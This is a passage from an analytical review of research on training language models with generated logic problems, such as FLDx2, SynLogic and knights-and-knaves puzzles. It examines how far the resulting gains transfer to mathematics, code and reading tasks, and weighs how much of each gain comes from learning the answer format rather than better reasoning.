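Other fine-tuning experiments have found wider benefits than the one with Qwen3.5-9B. In the broadest, Morishita and colleagues trained two models on FLDx2 and tested them on 31 benchmarks, from law-school exams to computer programming. Average scores rose in every category, but most on tests that resemble the training problems.

### The FLDx2 experiment

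The two models were the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's LLaMA-3.1. The team trained separate copies of each on four program-generated corpora: FLDx2, its predecessor FLD, RuleTaker, and PARARULE-Plus, which enlarges a variant of RuleTaker. Each copy went through the problems once, learning to write the proof and the label from the facts and the hypothesis. The team did not train it to predict the facts, because that would have taught it to produce made-up statements.

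For most tests, the prompt included five solved examples. These are the 70-billion-parameter model's average scores, in per cent:

| Tests | Untrained | PARARULE-Plus | RuleTaker | FLD | FLDx2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 57.4 | 57.7 | 61.4 | 65.7 | 66.1 |
| Mathematics | 60.0 | 59.8 | 62.1 | 63.6 | 63.3 |
| Code | 46.2 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| Natural language inference | 73.7 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 75.3 | 76.1 |
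| Common sense, reading and science | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.4 | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| All tests | 60.0 | 60.4 | 62.7 | 64.2 | 64.4 |

"Untrained" here means without extra logic training. The last row also includes BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU, which are two collections of mixed questions, and a harder version of MMLU.

An average gain of 4.4 points is large for so little training. RuleTaker alone produced about 60% of it, although its problems are much simpler.

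### Most of the logic gain comes from generated tests

The logic average covers nine tests, and the gains on them range from nothing to 32 points:

| Test | 70B before | 70B after | Gain (70B) | Gain (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustLR | 49.6 | 81.6 | +32.0 | +19.4 |
| LogicNLI | 34.9 | 50.9 | +16.0 | +13.5 |
| AbductionRules | 84.0 | 95.7 | +11.7 | +33.1 |
| FOLIO | 58.9 | 66.7 | +7.8 | +4.5 |
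| LogiQA 2.0 | 64.3 | 69.4 | +5.1 | +3.2 |
| AR-LSAT | 21.5 | 25.0 | +3.5 | +0.4 |
| ReClor | 33.7 | 36.3 | +2.6 | +0.7 |
| ART | 85.4 | 85.5 | +0.1 | +2.7 |
| bAbI (deduction) | 83.8 | 83.5 | −0.3 | +7.1 |

The larger model's gains total 78.5 points, and RobustLR, LogicNLI and AbductionRules account for 59.7 of them, or about three quarters. Their share is slightly higher for the smaller model.

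LogicNLI is also synthetic. *LogicBench* (Parmar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) reports that its logical expressions were generated automatically and then filled in with names and attributes. RobustLR and AbductionRules appear to be generated from rules too. A model trained on FLDx2 would already have seen problems in a similar style. In one LogicNLI problem, Rhett is lazy and not modest, Vivian is confused, and anyone who is modest or not confused is not eager. Asked whether Rhett is confused, the model said yes before training, but afterwards correctly answered that the premises do not determine whether he is.

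This example shows the kind of improvement a remedy for hallucination needs to produce, but Morishita and colleagues chose it from problems that training had corrected. They don't report how many problems the model got right before training and wrong afterwards, or its accuracy on Unknown conclusions alone.

On the three exam-based tests, LogiQA 2.0, AR-LSAT and ReClor, the larger model gained 3.7 points on average and the smaller model gained 1.4. The models still missed most of the AR-LSAT and ReClor questions, so they had room to gain more. On AR-LSAT, where guessing gives 20%, the larger model scored 25% after fine-tuning, while QwQ-32B, a reasoning model with fewer parameters, scored 92%.

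The most encouraging result in the table is on FOLIO, where the larger model gained 7.8 points on human-written sentences. The paper does not report whether the gain was concentrated in the stories built from templates.

Morishita and colleagues also report a surprising improvement in abduction, even though FLDx2 contains only deduction. The improvement was mostly limited to AbductionRules, the more formal of the two abduction tests. The other test, ART, requires common sense, such as inferring a burglary from a broken window and a ransacked room. The smaller model gained 33.1 points on AbductionRules and 2.7 on ART. The larger model also improved on AbductionRules, but its ART score did not change.

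### Mathematics, code and knowledge

The larger model's mathematics average rose by 3.3 points, nearly all of it from GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Three of the five scores in the average are for GSM8K with different prompts, and they rose by 2.4, 5.2 and 7.6 points. The scores on MATH, which has much harder problems, and MathQA rose by only 0.7 and 0.4. Logic training therefore helped with short chains of everyday arithmetic but did little for advanced mathematics.

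The code gains were larger. On HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, the score rose from 32.3% to 42.6%, or about 17 more of its 164 problems. Scores rose from 29.8% to 38.7% on C++ problems and from 76.6% to 78.6% on Go problems. Morishita and colleagues cite studies in which training on code improved logical reasoning, and suggest that training on logic also improves coding.

However, the copy trained on PARARULE-Plus gained 3.0 points on code, nearly half of FLDx2's 6.2, even though its logic and mathematics scores barely moved. Better logic therefore probably doesn't explain that part of FLDx2's gain. The models may have become better at producing complete answers, or the code scores may be noisy; the paper gives no margins of error for them.

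Natural language inference tests, in which a model judges whether one sentence supports or contradicts another, can show whether logic training makes a model too literal. Nothing in "An Indian woman is dancing with her partner" states that the woman is moving, so a strict reader could call that conclusion Unknown. The model answered Unknown before logic training and accepted the conclusion afterward. Its average across the four inference tests rose from 73.7% to 76.1%. FLDx2 contains only invented facts, so the knowledge that dancers move must have come from earlier training. The model apparently learned stricter deduction while still using what it already knew.

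Scores on tests that depend mainly on knowledge hardly changed, as expected, since the training supplied no facts. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, went from 40.7% to 40.6%, and SciQ stayed at 98.5%. MMLU-Pro, the harder version of MMLU, rose from 50.7% to 54.4%, perhaps because more of its questions need several steps of reasoning.

### Are all four design principles necessary?

FLDx2 follows four principles: arbitrary content, problems with insufficient premises, varied deductions and varied wording. To test them, Morishita and colleagues trained the smaller model on versions of the corpus that each lacked one feature. They concluded that "each principle is indispensable".

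| Training data | Logic | All tests, as published | All tests except WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 47.9 | 47.1 |
| Full FLDx2 | 52.2 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| Vocabulary of 100 words | 52.2 | 51.4 | 51.4 |
| No distractors | 49.9 | 50.6 | 50.6 |
| Two deduction rules | 50.4 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| One-step proofs only | 51.5 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| One wording per formula | 52.2 | 51.3 | 51.3 |

In the published averages, every reduced version does worse than the full one, but the averages do not seem to cover the same tests. The full version's average is the mean of 38 scores, since some benchmarks have several. The mean of the same 38 scores for the 100-word version is 51.6, but the published figure is 51.4. The published averages for all five reduced versions match the scores only if one score is left out, apparently the one for WinoGrande, a common-sense test on which the full version got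 78.1%. The last column leaves out WinoGrande for every version.

In this comparison, shrinking the vocabulary from about 100,000 words to 100 did not lower the results, and neither did using a single wording. The logic scores were identical for these two versions and the full corpus. Distractors and a variety of rules do seem to matter, but even the version without distractors kept more than 80% of the overall gain.

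The vocabulary result doesn't fit well with the theory behind FLDx2, although a hundred words in random combinations may already be arbitrary enough. The experiment also doesn't show how much the problems labeled Unknown contribute, because the paper describes the second reduction only as leaving out distractors.

The comparison between FLD and FLDx2 supports the same reading. FLDx2 has a larger vocabulary, more rules, more deceptive distractors and more templates than FLD. These changes raised the overall average by 0.2 points for the larger model and 0.1 for the smaller one, though FLD did slightly better on mathematics.

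The gains from RuleTaker and PARARULE-Plus differ much more. RuleTaker raised the larger model's average by 2.7 points and PARARULE-Plus raised it by 0.4. The paper's comparison lists the two datasets as having the same vocabulary size, kind of distractors, number of rules, proof lengths and variety of wording, so some property that the four principles do not describe must account for the gap. That property may be difficulty, since a model learns little from problems it can already solve.

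### Sentences or symbols?

Two studies suggest that leaving a generator's formulas as symbols, instead of translating them into English, would reduce transfer to other tasks, although it would be simpler and would avoid mistranslation.

Hua, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built ContextHub, the dataset in *Disentangling Logic*, by generating 256 logical templates and having a language model fill them with subjects from Wikipedia's categories. In one abstract problem, "vxkgr or caunc" implies "ybyz", "ybyz" is false, and the question is whether "caunc" is true. The answer is no. The matching geography problem has the same structure and the same answer: uplift or powerful erosion produces tall, steep mountains, an area has no such mountains, and the question is whether powerful erosion has shaped it.

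The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and three of Alibaba's Qwen models on either 1,280 abstract problems or 1,280 contextual ones. Models trained on abstract problems did well on abstract tests but much worse on contextual ones, especially at higher difficulty. Models trained on contextual problems improved on both, and GPT-3.5 came close to a perfect score at the easiest levels. GPT-3.5 did about as well, and sometimes better, when all its training problems came from a single domain instead of a mix.

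These tests measure transfer to new wording, because the training and test problems share the same 256 templates. A model could remember the answer to a template and recognise that template in a new setting. The 2024 version of *Disentangling Logic* also discloses that one in eleven contextual test problems had been in the contextual training set. It reports an exception at the hardest level, where the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model did slightly better on contextual problems after abstract training than after contextual training. When a problem has more than a dozen propositions, the story may hide the structure the model is supposed to learn.

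In *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 9,500 FLD problems and 3,200 from ProntoQA, another generated dataset. The solutions were written in English or in one of three symbolic styles. The first symbolic style defines every symbol and translates all the facts, the second keeps only the facts the proof needs, and the third uses symbols without defining them. The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

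| Training or prompt | FLD | ProntoQA | Multi-LogiEval | FOLIO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.7 | 64.6 | 40.5 | 54.7 |
| No training, solved examples in the prompt | 41.0 | 48.9 | 59.4 | 46.5 |
| English solutions | 67.5 | 99.6 | 71.3 | 57.1 |
| Symbols with definitions | 63.2 | 99.8 | 59.7 | 56.2 |
| Symbols, needed facts only | 66.7 | 91.0 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Symbols without definitions | 52.8 | 98.8 | 53.9 | 48.3 |

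The training problems came from FLD and ProntoQA, so Multi-LogiEval and FOLIO are the better tests of transfer. Training on English solutions worked best on both. On Multi-LogiEval, a set of multi-step problems, it beat training on the best symbolic style by 11.6 points. On FOLIO, it beat the untrained model by 2.4 points, or five of the 203 questions, which is well within sampling error.

Zhou and colleagues also used GPT-4.1-mini to judge individual proof steps. Models trained on symbolic styles were more likely to apply exactly one rule per step, while those trained on English more often added redundant steps or combined several rules in one step. A developer who wants a program to check each step might therefore accept lower accuracy to get proofs that are easier to check.

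### A ten-point gain that may not generalise

*LogiNumSynth* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines logic with arithmetic. Its program generates people with numerical attributes and rules for calculating new values. For example, if one person helps another, the second person's "cold" value is three times the first person's "low" value minus 9. Solving a problem means finding the value of one attribute, which may take up to six steps.

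The team fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B, on 5,000 such problems at a time. Both models' scores rose on all 14 outside benchmarks. The best-known result is Qwen's rise on FOLIO from 52.4% to 62.6%. Llama gained half a point on the same test, or one question.

The perfect record of 28 gains is less impressive than it looks, because Liu, Li and colleagues trained separate copies for different benchmarks, set the learning rate for each benchmark, and used that benchmark's validation questions during training. A user gets one model for every task, and the study does not show that any single copy improved on all 14 tests.

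The learning rate, which controls how far each training step can move the model's parameters, was also extremely low in many of the LogiNumSynth experiments. The rates ranged from 0.0000005 down to 0.000000008, whereas Hua and colleagues used 0.0003 with a similar fine-tuning method. At the lowest rates, training can hardly have changed the model, so some of the smaller gains are probably noise.

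Llama's largest gain was on LogiQA, from 12.9% to 23.4%. Guessing among four options would give 25%. Since Llama scored about half of that before fine-tuning, it was probably failing to give a usable answer to many questions, and it may have learned mainly to name one of the options.

### Logic or the answer format?

A fine-tuned model can score higher because it reasons better or because it has learned the answer format that the scoring program expects. The FLDx2 results show signs of the second effect. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult, mostly multiple-choice tasks, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 6.5% before fine-tuning when it was given no solved examples and not asked to reason step by step. Guessing would score far higher on such questions, so the model must often have answered in a format that the scoring program did not accept.

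When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but gave no examples, FLDx2 training raised the score from 50.1% to 60.8%. With three solved examples, it raised the score only from 82.1% to 83.6%. The examples alone added 32 points to the model's score before FLDx2 training, which suggests that much of the 10.7-point gain without them came from learning how to respond. The pattern is weaker on GSM8K, where training raised the score with step-by-step prompts by 7.6 points without examples and 5.2 with them.

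Zhou and colleagues' experiment supports this interpretation. On Multi-LogiEval, solved examples raised the untrained Llama model's score from 40.5% to 59.4%, well over half of its gain from training on English solutions. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 61.3% with examples, only three points below its score after training (64.3%).

Learning the format cannot explain all of the gains, however. Most of the logic tests in the FLDx2 study included five solved examples, so even the model without the logic training had seen the expected form of the answer, and the RobustLR score still rose by 32 points. Training the larger model on PARARULE-Plus in the same way raised its logic average by only 0.3 points, so practice with facts, a hypothesis and a label was evidently not enough. This is only a partial control, because PARARULE-Plus also contains logic. If its problems were too easy, the model may have changed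 too little to learn a new format or anything else.

*LogicBench* controls best for format. Parmar and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write short stories that each require one inference rule, then fine-tuned T5-large, a small older model, on an enlarged set of them to make LogicT5. They then fine-tuned both LogicT5 and the original T5-large on the training questions of four other datasets. Both models were therefore trained on the format of each test, but only LogicT5 had the extra logic training. In the table, "separately" means they trained a copy on each dataset alone, and "together" means they trained one copy on all four.

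| Test | T5-large, separately | LogicT5, separately | T5-large, together | LogicT5, together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 69.6 | 71.2 | 83.8 | 85.6 |
| LogicNLI | 82.3 | 84.4 | 68.2 | 69.8 |
| LogiQA | 16.8 | 16.9 | 21.8 | 19.7 |
| ReClor | 35.4 | 36.8 | 42.8 | 40.0 |

The gains on FOLIO and LogicNLI shrank to about two points, and in the joint training LogicT5 lost 2.1 points on LogiQA and 2.8 on ReClor. As with FLDx2, the benefit is concentrated on formal problems, with little or none on exam questions. But T5-large is far weaker than LLaMA-3.1, and its LogiQA scores are all below chance. By contrast, its 83.8% on FOLIO is higher than the 80.7% that fine-tuned GPT-4 achieved, so the two studies may not have used the same version of the task.

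Faults in the stories may also have limited what LogicT5 could learn. When Parmar and colleagues checked 500 stories for their evaluation set, they found that about 15% stated the conclusion outright and about 8% lacked a premise that the conclusion needed. They corrected these by hand. If the enlarged training set contained the same faults uncorrected, about 8% of its stories would have trained the model to accept an unsupported conclusion.

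FOLIO allows a rough comparison across all these experiments except ContextHub. Training on generated logic with English solutions raised the FOLIO score by 7.8 and 4.5 points for the two LLaMA-3.1 models in the FLDx2 study, and by 2.4 for the one that Zhou's team trained. The gains were 10.2 and 0.5 points in the LogiNumSynth study, and 1.6 and 1.8 for LogicT5. The median gain is 2.4 points, and most of the gains are too small to be convincing individually. But it's unlikely that all seven results would be gains if the training did nothing, even allowing for researchers' tendency to publish successes.

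A direct test would train a model on FLDx2 with each proof and label attached to the wrong problem, keeping the layout, vocabulary and set of labels the same. The model would get the same practice in writing proofs and choosing labels without learning which conclusions follow from the premises. The difference between its scores and those of a model trained on the correct version would measure how much of the improvement comes from logic. Morishita and colleagues report no such comparison.

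## Does reinforcement learning on logic puzzles carry over to mathematics, code and other subjects?

The models trained on FLDx2 learned by copying written proofs. Several teams have instead trained models only on logic puzzles, using reinforcement learning, in which a model finds its own solutions. The models' scores on human-written mathematics problems usually rose, by as much as 24 points. But models that also train on mathematics gain very little extra from the puzzles, and practice on one kind of puzzle often doesn't help with another.

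### Rewarding results instead of copying solutions

Most of these teams used an algorithm called GRPO, which scores each of the model's attempts at a problem relative to the others:

score = (reward − mean reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the incorrect ones less likely.

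Training a model to imitate someone else's solutions pushes it towards every word of them, including phrasing it would never have used, and this can displace habits it needs for other tasks. GRPO trains the model only on text it wrote itself, and can strengthen habits that are useful beyond puzzles, such as checking a step or abandoning an approach that fails. When Liu, Fan and colleagues trained models on SynLogic, the average response grew to about 2,500 tokens for the smaller model and 4,000 for the larger, and more responses included phrases such as "recheck" and "try again".

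Kabra and colleagues compared imitation with reinforcement learning by training two small Qwen3 models on GSM-Infinite, a generator of arithmetic word problems, and testing them on HotpotQA's questions about Wikipedia articles. For the model with 0.6 billion parameters, imitation worked better on the arithmetic (77% against 65%), but its HotpotQA score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, rose more with reinforcement learning (from 35.7 to 47.9) than with imitation (to 40.0). For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the HotpotQA score rose from 59.4 to 66.6 with reinforcement learning and fell to 57.6 with imitation. The models imitated solutions produced by the generator, and more natural solutions might have transferred better.

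*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports the same pattern in a model trained to produce mathematical counterexamples. On GSM8K's school word problems, the model scored 83% before training, 82% after imitation and 88% after reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning can transfer too, as FLDx2 showed, and it also produced the wider gains that Helff and colleagues report for SLR, the train puzzles. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rose from 63.3% to 66.1% on MMLU, from 42.6% to 59.7% on its high-school statistics questions, and from 30.1% to 31.0% on LogiQA. Qwen3-8B gained 6.1 points on MMLU but scored 18.1% on the statistics questions before and after training, which is worse than guessing. It was probably failing to answer in the expected form, so some of its gains elsewhere may come from learning that form. The team's one reinforcement-learning run used a 1.5-billion-parameter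 model and stopped at level 7 of 20, when the rewards collapsed. They tested that model only on SLR's own puzzles, so the run is not evidence of transfer to other subjects.

### Gains in mathematics

Three studies trained models on puzzles by reinforcement learning and tested them on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems written by people. Liu, Fan and colleagues used SynLogic's mixture of puzzles. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used about 5,400 knights-and-knaves puzzles. *When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 5,000 knights-and-knaves puzzles in one run and 5,000 puzzles of 36 other types in another. In the table, "base" marks a model that had not yet been trained to follow instructions, and scores are percentages.

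| Model | Training puzzles | MATH500 before | MATH500 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B base | SynLogic | 64.6 | 71.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B base | SynLogic | 68.6 | 82.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | Knights and knaves | 56.4 | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | Knights and knaves | 69.0 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B base | Knights and knaves | 36.4 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-4B base | 36 puzzle types | 40.2 | 58.4 |

Qwen2.5-7B base starts at 64.6% in one study and 56.4% in another. That 8.2-point gap is larger than the 7.2 points the model gained from SynLogic, so how a team prompts a model and reads its answers can affect its score as much as training does. The starting scores for Qwen3-4B come from the first training step and ranged from 36.4% to 41.8% across four runs.

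Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions of the base models used for SynLogic score 76.4% (7B) and 82.2% (32B). Puzzle training therefore improved the 32B base model about as much as ordinary instruction tuning did, and the 7B model not quite as much. On the harder AIME 2024 competition, puzzle training raised the 32B model's score from 4.5% to 19.6%, well above the instruction-tuned version's 10.0%. But a Qwen model of the same size trained on DeepSeek R1's solutions scored 72.6%.

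AIME has only 30 questions, so small changes in score mean little. Li, Pan and colleagues report that the base model's score rose from 10% to 20% after knights-and-knaves training, a gain of three questions, but elsewhere the same paper lists the trained model's score as 10%.

### Puzzles added to other training

Developers who want a model to be good at mathematics train it on mathematics, so a practical test of puzzles adds them to that training. Liu, Fan and colleagues trained the 32B base model on mathematics and code for the same number of steps, with and without 17,000 SynLogic puzzles.

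| Test | Mathematics and code | With SynLogic added |
|---|---|---|
| BBEH (mixed reasoning puzzles) | 18.5 | 28.6 |
| KOR-Bench (puzzles with unfamiliar rules) | 58.6 | 65.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 34.5 | 35.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 39.5 | 40.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.2 | 57.5 |

Training on the puzzles alone had raised the AIME score by 15 points, but adding them to mathematics training raised it by only 1.3. The gain on GPQA Diamond amounts to about five of its 198 questions. The gains on BBEH and KOR-Bench are much larger, but Liu, Fan and colleagues took many of SynLogic's puzzle types from those two benchmarks. They checked that no test puzzle appeared in the training data, so the scores show that the model can solve new puzzles, though not necessarily new kinds of puzzle.

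The extra benefit for mathematics was also small in other studies. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on knights and knaves and then on mathematics, and it scored 82.9% on MATH500, compared with 82.8% after training on mathematics alone. These scores come from a final evaluation and are higher than those recorded during training. Starting with the 36 puzzle types instead gave 79.7%. Li, Pan and colleagues found that adding puzzles to mathematics training raised the average of three mathematics tests from 47.5% to 49.7%.

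Puzzles may still be a useful substitute for mathematics problems, which are harder to come by. In the 32B experiment, puzzles made up about 28% of the combined data, so the model presumably saw fewer mathematics and code problems, yet it did at least as well on both. In a smaller trial with the 7B model, half the training problems were puzzles, and the mathematics scores roughly matched those from training on mathematics alone.

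### Code, and the cost of a narrow format

The study by Li, Pan and colleagues compares the widest range of training data on one model. Besides knights and knaves puzzles, they used 2,400 grid puzzles from the website Logic Puzzle Baron, with answers supplied by DeepSeek-R1 because the set had no answer key. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B base. People wrote the math problems in MATH500 and the short programming tasks in HumanEval and MBPP, while programs generated the two puzzle tests.

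| Trained on | MATH500 | HumanEval | MBPP | Knights and knaves | Zebra puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 56.4 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 17.9 | 0.3 |
| Knights and knaves | 68.4 | 60.4 | 51.8 | 94.3 | 30.7 |
| Grid puzzles | 69.0 | 74.4 | 61.6 | 16.6 | 34.6 |
| Both kinds of puzzle | 67.6 | 78.7 | 64.0 | 89.3 | 34.7 |
| Mathematics | 76.0 | 82.0 | 39.2 | 26.7 | 21.5 |
| Code | 50.8 | 80.5 | 67.4 | 13.9 | 31.2 |

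Training on knights-and-knaves puzzles lowered both code scores, one by about 10 points and the other by about 13. Training on both kinds of puzzle raised the HumanEval score by 8.6 points and left the MBPP score almost unchanged. Li, Pan and colleagues suggest that the variety kept the model from settling into one fixed format.

The format does seem to explain much of the damage. The team also tested the trained models with different templates, the standard text that surrounds each question. On MBPP, the knights-and-knaves model scored 51.8% with the template used in training, 64.4% with Qwen's usual template and 3.0% with no template. The 64.4% score was almost the same as the base model's before training. The instruction-tuned version was even more sensitive, scoring 73.2% on MATH500 with the training template and 1.8% with Qwen's. Changing the surrounding text doesn't remove a model's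 mathematical knowledge, so the lower score must come from how the model responds, though the failure affects users just the same.

The zebra column shows the same effect in reverse. The base model solved almost no zebra puzzles. Training on code, an unrelated subject, raised this to 31%, about the same as training on knights and knaves puzzles did. The instruction-tuned model solved 31.5% with no extra training, so much of the base model's apparent gain in logic probably came from learning to follow the instructions.

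Puzzle training sometimes hurt performance even on other puzzles when the starting model could already follow instructions. The instruction-tuned model's score on knights and knaves rose from 10.1% to 99.1%, but its zebra score fell from 31.5% to 17.9%. Training it on the grid puzzles lowered its score on Countdown, a generated game of combining numbers to reach a target, from 24.4% to 2.5%. The Countdown score rose at first and then fell as training continued, which suggests that the model overfitted to the grid format.

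Mixing subjects does not reliably prevent these losses. Adding puzzles to mathematics training lowered the average code score from 64.2% to 44.9%, while adding them to code training raised it from 74.0% to 74.9%. A developer who adds puzzles therefore needs to keep some code in the mixture and test the model on code afterwards.

### Mathematics improves easily, but logic does not

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B base on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time and tested it on all four. MATH500 and GPQA (the science test) contain human-written questions, and the other two tests contain puzzles like those in the corresponding training sets. Each cell gives the scores at the first and last training steps.

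| Trained on | MATH500 | GPQA | Knights and knaves | 36 puzzle types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 → 66.3 | 10.7 → 19.6 | 21.3 → 30.3 | 2.1 → 5.9 |
| Science | 41.8 → 62.6 | 9.6 → 36.9 | 22.3 → 25.9 | 1.5 → 3.9 |
| Knights and knaves | 36.4 → 60.6 | 8.1 → 21.5 | 21.1 → 97.7 | 2.8 → 6.2 |
| 36 puzzle types | 40.2 → 58.4 | 10.7 → 29.2 | 20.1 → 32.9 | 2.3 → 29.0 |

Mathematics scores rose by 18 to 26 points whatever the model trained on. The model became good at knights-and-knaves puzzles only when it trained on them; after training on any other subject, it scored about 26% to 33% on them.

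The model trained on knights-and-knaves puzzles gained 24 points in mathematics but only three on the 36 other puzzle types. If the training had improved mathematics by teaching logic, it should have helped at least as much with the other puzzles. The gain on MATH500 therefore probably came from something more general than deduction, such as working for longer or giving answers in a usable form. The science scores support this reading. Knights-and-knaves training raised the model's GPQA score from around 10% to 21.5%, still below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the gain is hardly evidence of better scientific reasoning.

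Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already been trained on a lot of mathematics but few logic puzzles, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out its mathematical ability, while it had to learn the puzzles from scratch. They did not test this explanation, but a developer could by repeating the experiment on models previously trained on different amounts of mathematics.

The 97.7% figure comes from a test that uses the same kind of puzzle as the training set, so it measures practice at that puzzle more than skill in logic. The final evaluation gives 88.1% for the same kind of training.

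*Gym-V* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller difference between subjects. The study trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, on generated visual puzzles in six categories, and tested it on two kinds of puzzle in each category that it had never practised. Logic training raised the logic score by 9.0 points, and training on any one of the other five categories raised it by 5.8 to 9.9. Logic training also raised the cognition score (visual patterns and rotations) by 11.0 points but did not improve the graph score. Narrow training again made the model worse in another category, as it scored 3.4 points lower on planning puzzles after practising geometry than it had before any training.

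Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) report similar transfer in text in *Reasoning Gym*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on one category of generated tasks at a time. Logic training raised its score on pattern-recognition ("cognition") tasks by 13.3 points, from 11.6% to 24.9%, and on graph tasks from 19.8% to 28.9%. Its score rose 2.9 points on algorithmic tasks and fell 0.8 points on games. Training on games raised the cognition score by almost as much, 13.1 points, so the gain was not particular to logic. All of these tests are generated puzzles, and the team did not test the logic-trained model on human-written problems.

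The order of training also matters. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on knights and knaves and then on science, its accuracy on the puzzles was 5.1 points lower than with the puzzles alone. When science came first, it was 7.6 points lower. Forgetting could explain the first drop but not the second, because there the puzzles came last. Training on science, then mathematics, then logic gave only 63.8% on knights and knaves, while mixing all three from the start gave 95.4%, so a developer who adds logic to other training should probably mix it in.

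### Questions about real text

Answering questions about documents is a more relevant test of a remedy for hallucination than mathematics is. Kabra and colleagues trained several small models on data from one of four generators: GSM-Infinite, knights and knaves, puzzles about family relationships, and PhantomWiki, which produces encyclopaedia articles about invented people. They tested the models on five sets of questions that require combining facts from several passages. Every prompt included the necessary passages along with irrelevant ones. The questions concern real facts, except in one set, which people rewrote to contradict Wikipedia so that a model could not answer from memory.

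Scores rose on all five tests. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, gained most from PhantomWiki, the generator most similar to the tests, which raised its scores by 56% to 131%. These percentages are large partly because its initial scores were low, and larger models improved more gradually. Each model saw its 10,000 training problems only once, so testing every 500 steps shows the effect of adding data. Qwen3-0.6B's scores on the real questions kept rising with the number of generated problems, with no sign of the overfitting that imitation produced.

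The reasoning seemed to improve along with the answers. Two of the tests include correct answers for the intermediate steps, such as the name of the person whose birthplace the question asks about. As training went on, more of the model's solutions contained these intermediate answers, although the reward depended only on the final one. This doesn't prove that each step was sound, because a longer solution has more chances to mention the right name.

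### Did the models already have the ability?

Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that a model sometimes finds. The main objection to the results above is therefore that training on puzzles may only bring out an ability the base model already had. If so, a method that needs less compute might do the same, and models that have already had plenty of reinforcement learning would gain little.

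The simplest objection is that models only learn where to put the answer. Kabra and colleagues tested this by rewarding models for placing an answer between the required tags, whether or not it was right. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score on HotpotQA rose from 2 to 43, so a reward unrelated to correctness can produce a large gain. Qwen3-0.6B rose only from 36 to 38, compared with the 12 points it had gained from GSM-Infinite, so most of that model's improvement did not come from learning the format.

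Kabra and colleagues draw the same conclusion for Qwen3-1.7B from weaker evidence. The format reward alone raised its HotpotQA score from 59 to 64, and training on GSM-Infinite raised it to 67. The format reward's five-point gain could be noise, but if it is real, it accounts for most of the eight-point improvement.

*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) makes the broader version of the objection more plausible. It trained one base model in four ways, varying the prompts and the source of reward. One version was trained on ordinary chat prompts, with a second model scoring its responses without seeing reference answers. This raised the base model's MATH500 score from 71.6% to 79.2%, while training on mathematics with checked answers raised it to 79.8%. On HumanEval, training on mathematics, web questions or chat each raised the score by 24 to 26 points. Gains of this size after puzzle training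 are therefore weak evidence that the puzzles' logic was responsible.

However, better formatting explains little of those gains. Before training, only 1.8% of answers on MATH500 had correct reasoning in the wrong format. The share with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to about 20% or 21% after training, so the models did reason more reliably, although the choice of training material made little difference.

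Researchers also use repeated attempts to distinguish new abilities from old ones. Pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a base model solves a problem in 10% of its attempts, it has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. Training that raises the 10% to 50% therefore mostly makes the model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find. If training only improves reliability, the base model's pass@k should catch up with the trained model's as *k* grows.

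In *Where and What to Reward?*, the three versions tested this way outperformed the base model on AIME problems at every *k* up to 32. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) is more relevant to logic because it trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on constraint puzzles, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. It reports that the reinforcement learning stage improved performance on hard mathematics. A bonus for unusual reasoning added another seven points at pass@32.

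Even these results do not settle the matter, because 32 attempts are too few to reveal rare abilities. If training raises the chance of solving a problem from 1% to 5% per attempt, pass@32 rises from 28% to 81%, although the base model could already solve it. The distinction between gaining a new ability and using an existing one more reliably may not matter in practice, since a user who asks once will hardly benefit from an ability that appears in 1% of attempts.

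Kabra and colleagues trained models on problems set in fictional worlds, which a model cannot solve by recalling facts. The models also improved on new worlds with longer chains of facts than any in training. Memory therefore cannot explain those gains, but the models may have already been able to combine facts and learned to do it more consistently.

A more decisive control would be to give rewards at random. If training on knights and knaves puzzles improved mathematics scores as much with random rewards as with correct ones, the logic could not be the cause. None of the three studies that measured transfer from puzzles to MATH500 reports such a run.

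They also all use Qwen models, which may be unusually easy to improve in mathematics. Stojanovski and colleagues provide one of the few comparisons with another model family, though they trained on generated algebra, arithmetic and geometry problems instead of logic puzzles. On the human-written MATH test, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 48.5% to 58.2%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct trained for more steps but rose only from 45.1% to 46.2%, a gain that could be due to chance. Both models gained half a point on GSM8K.

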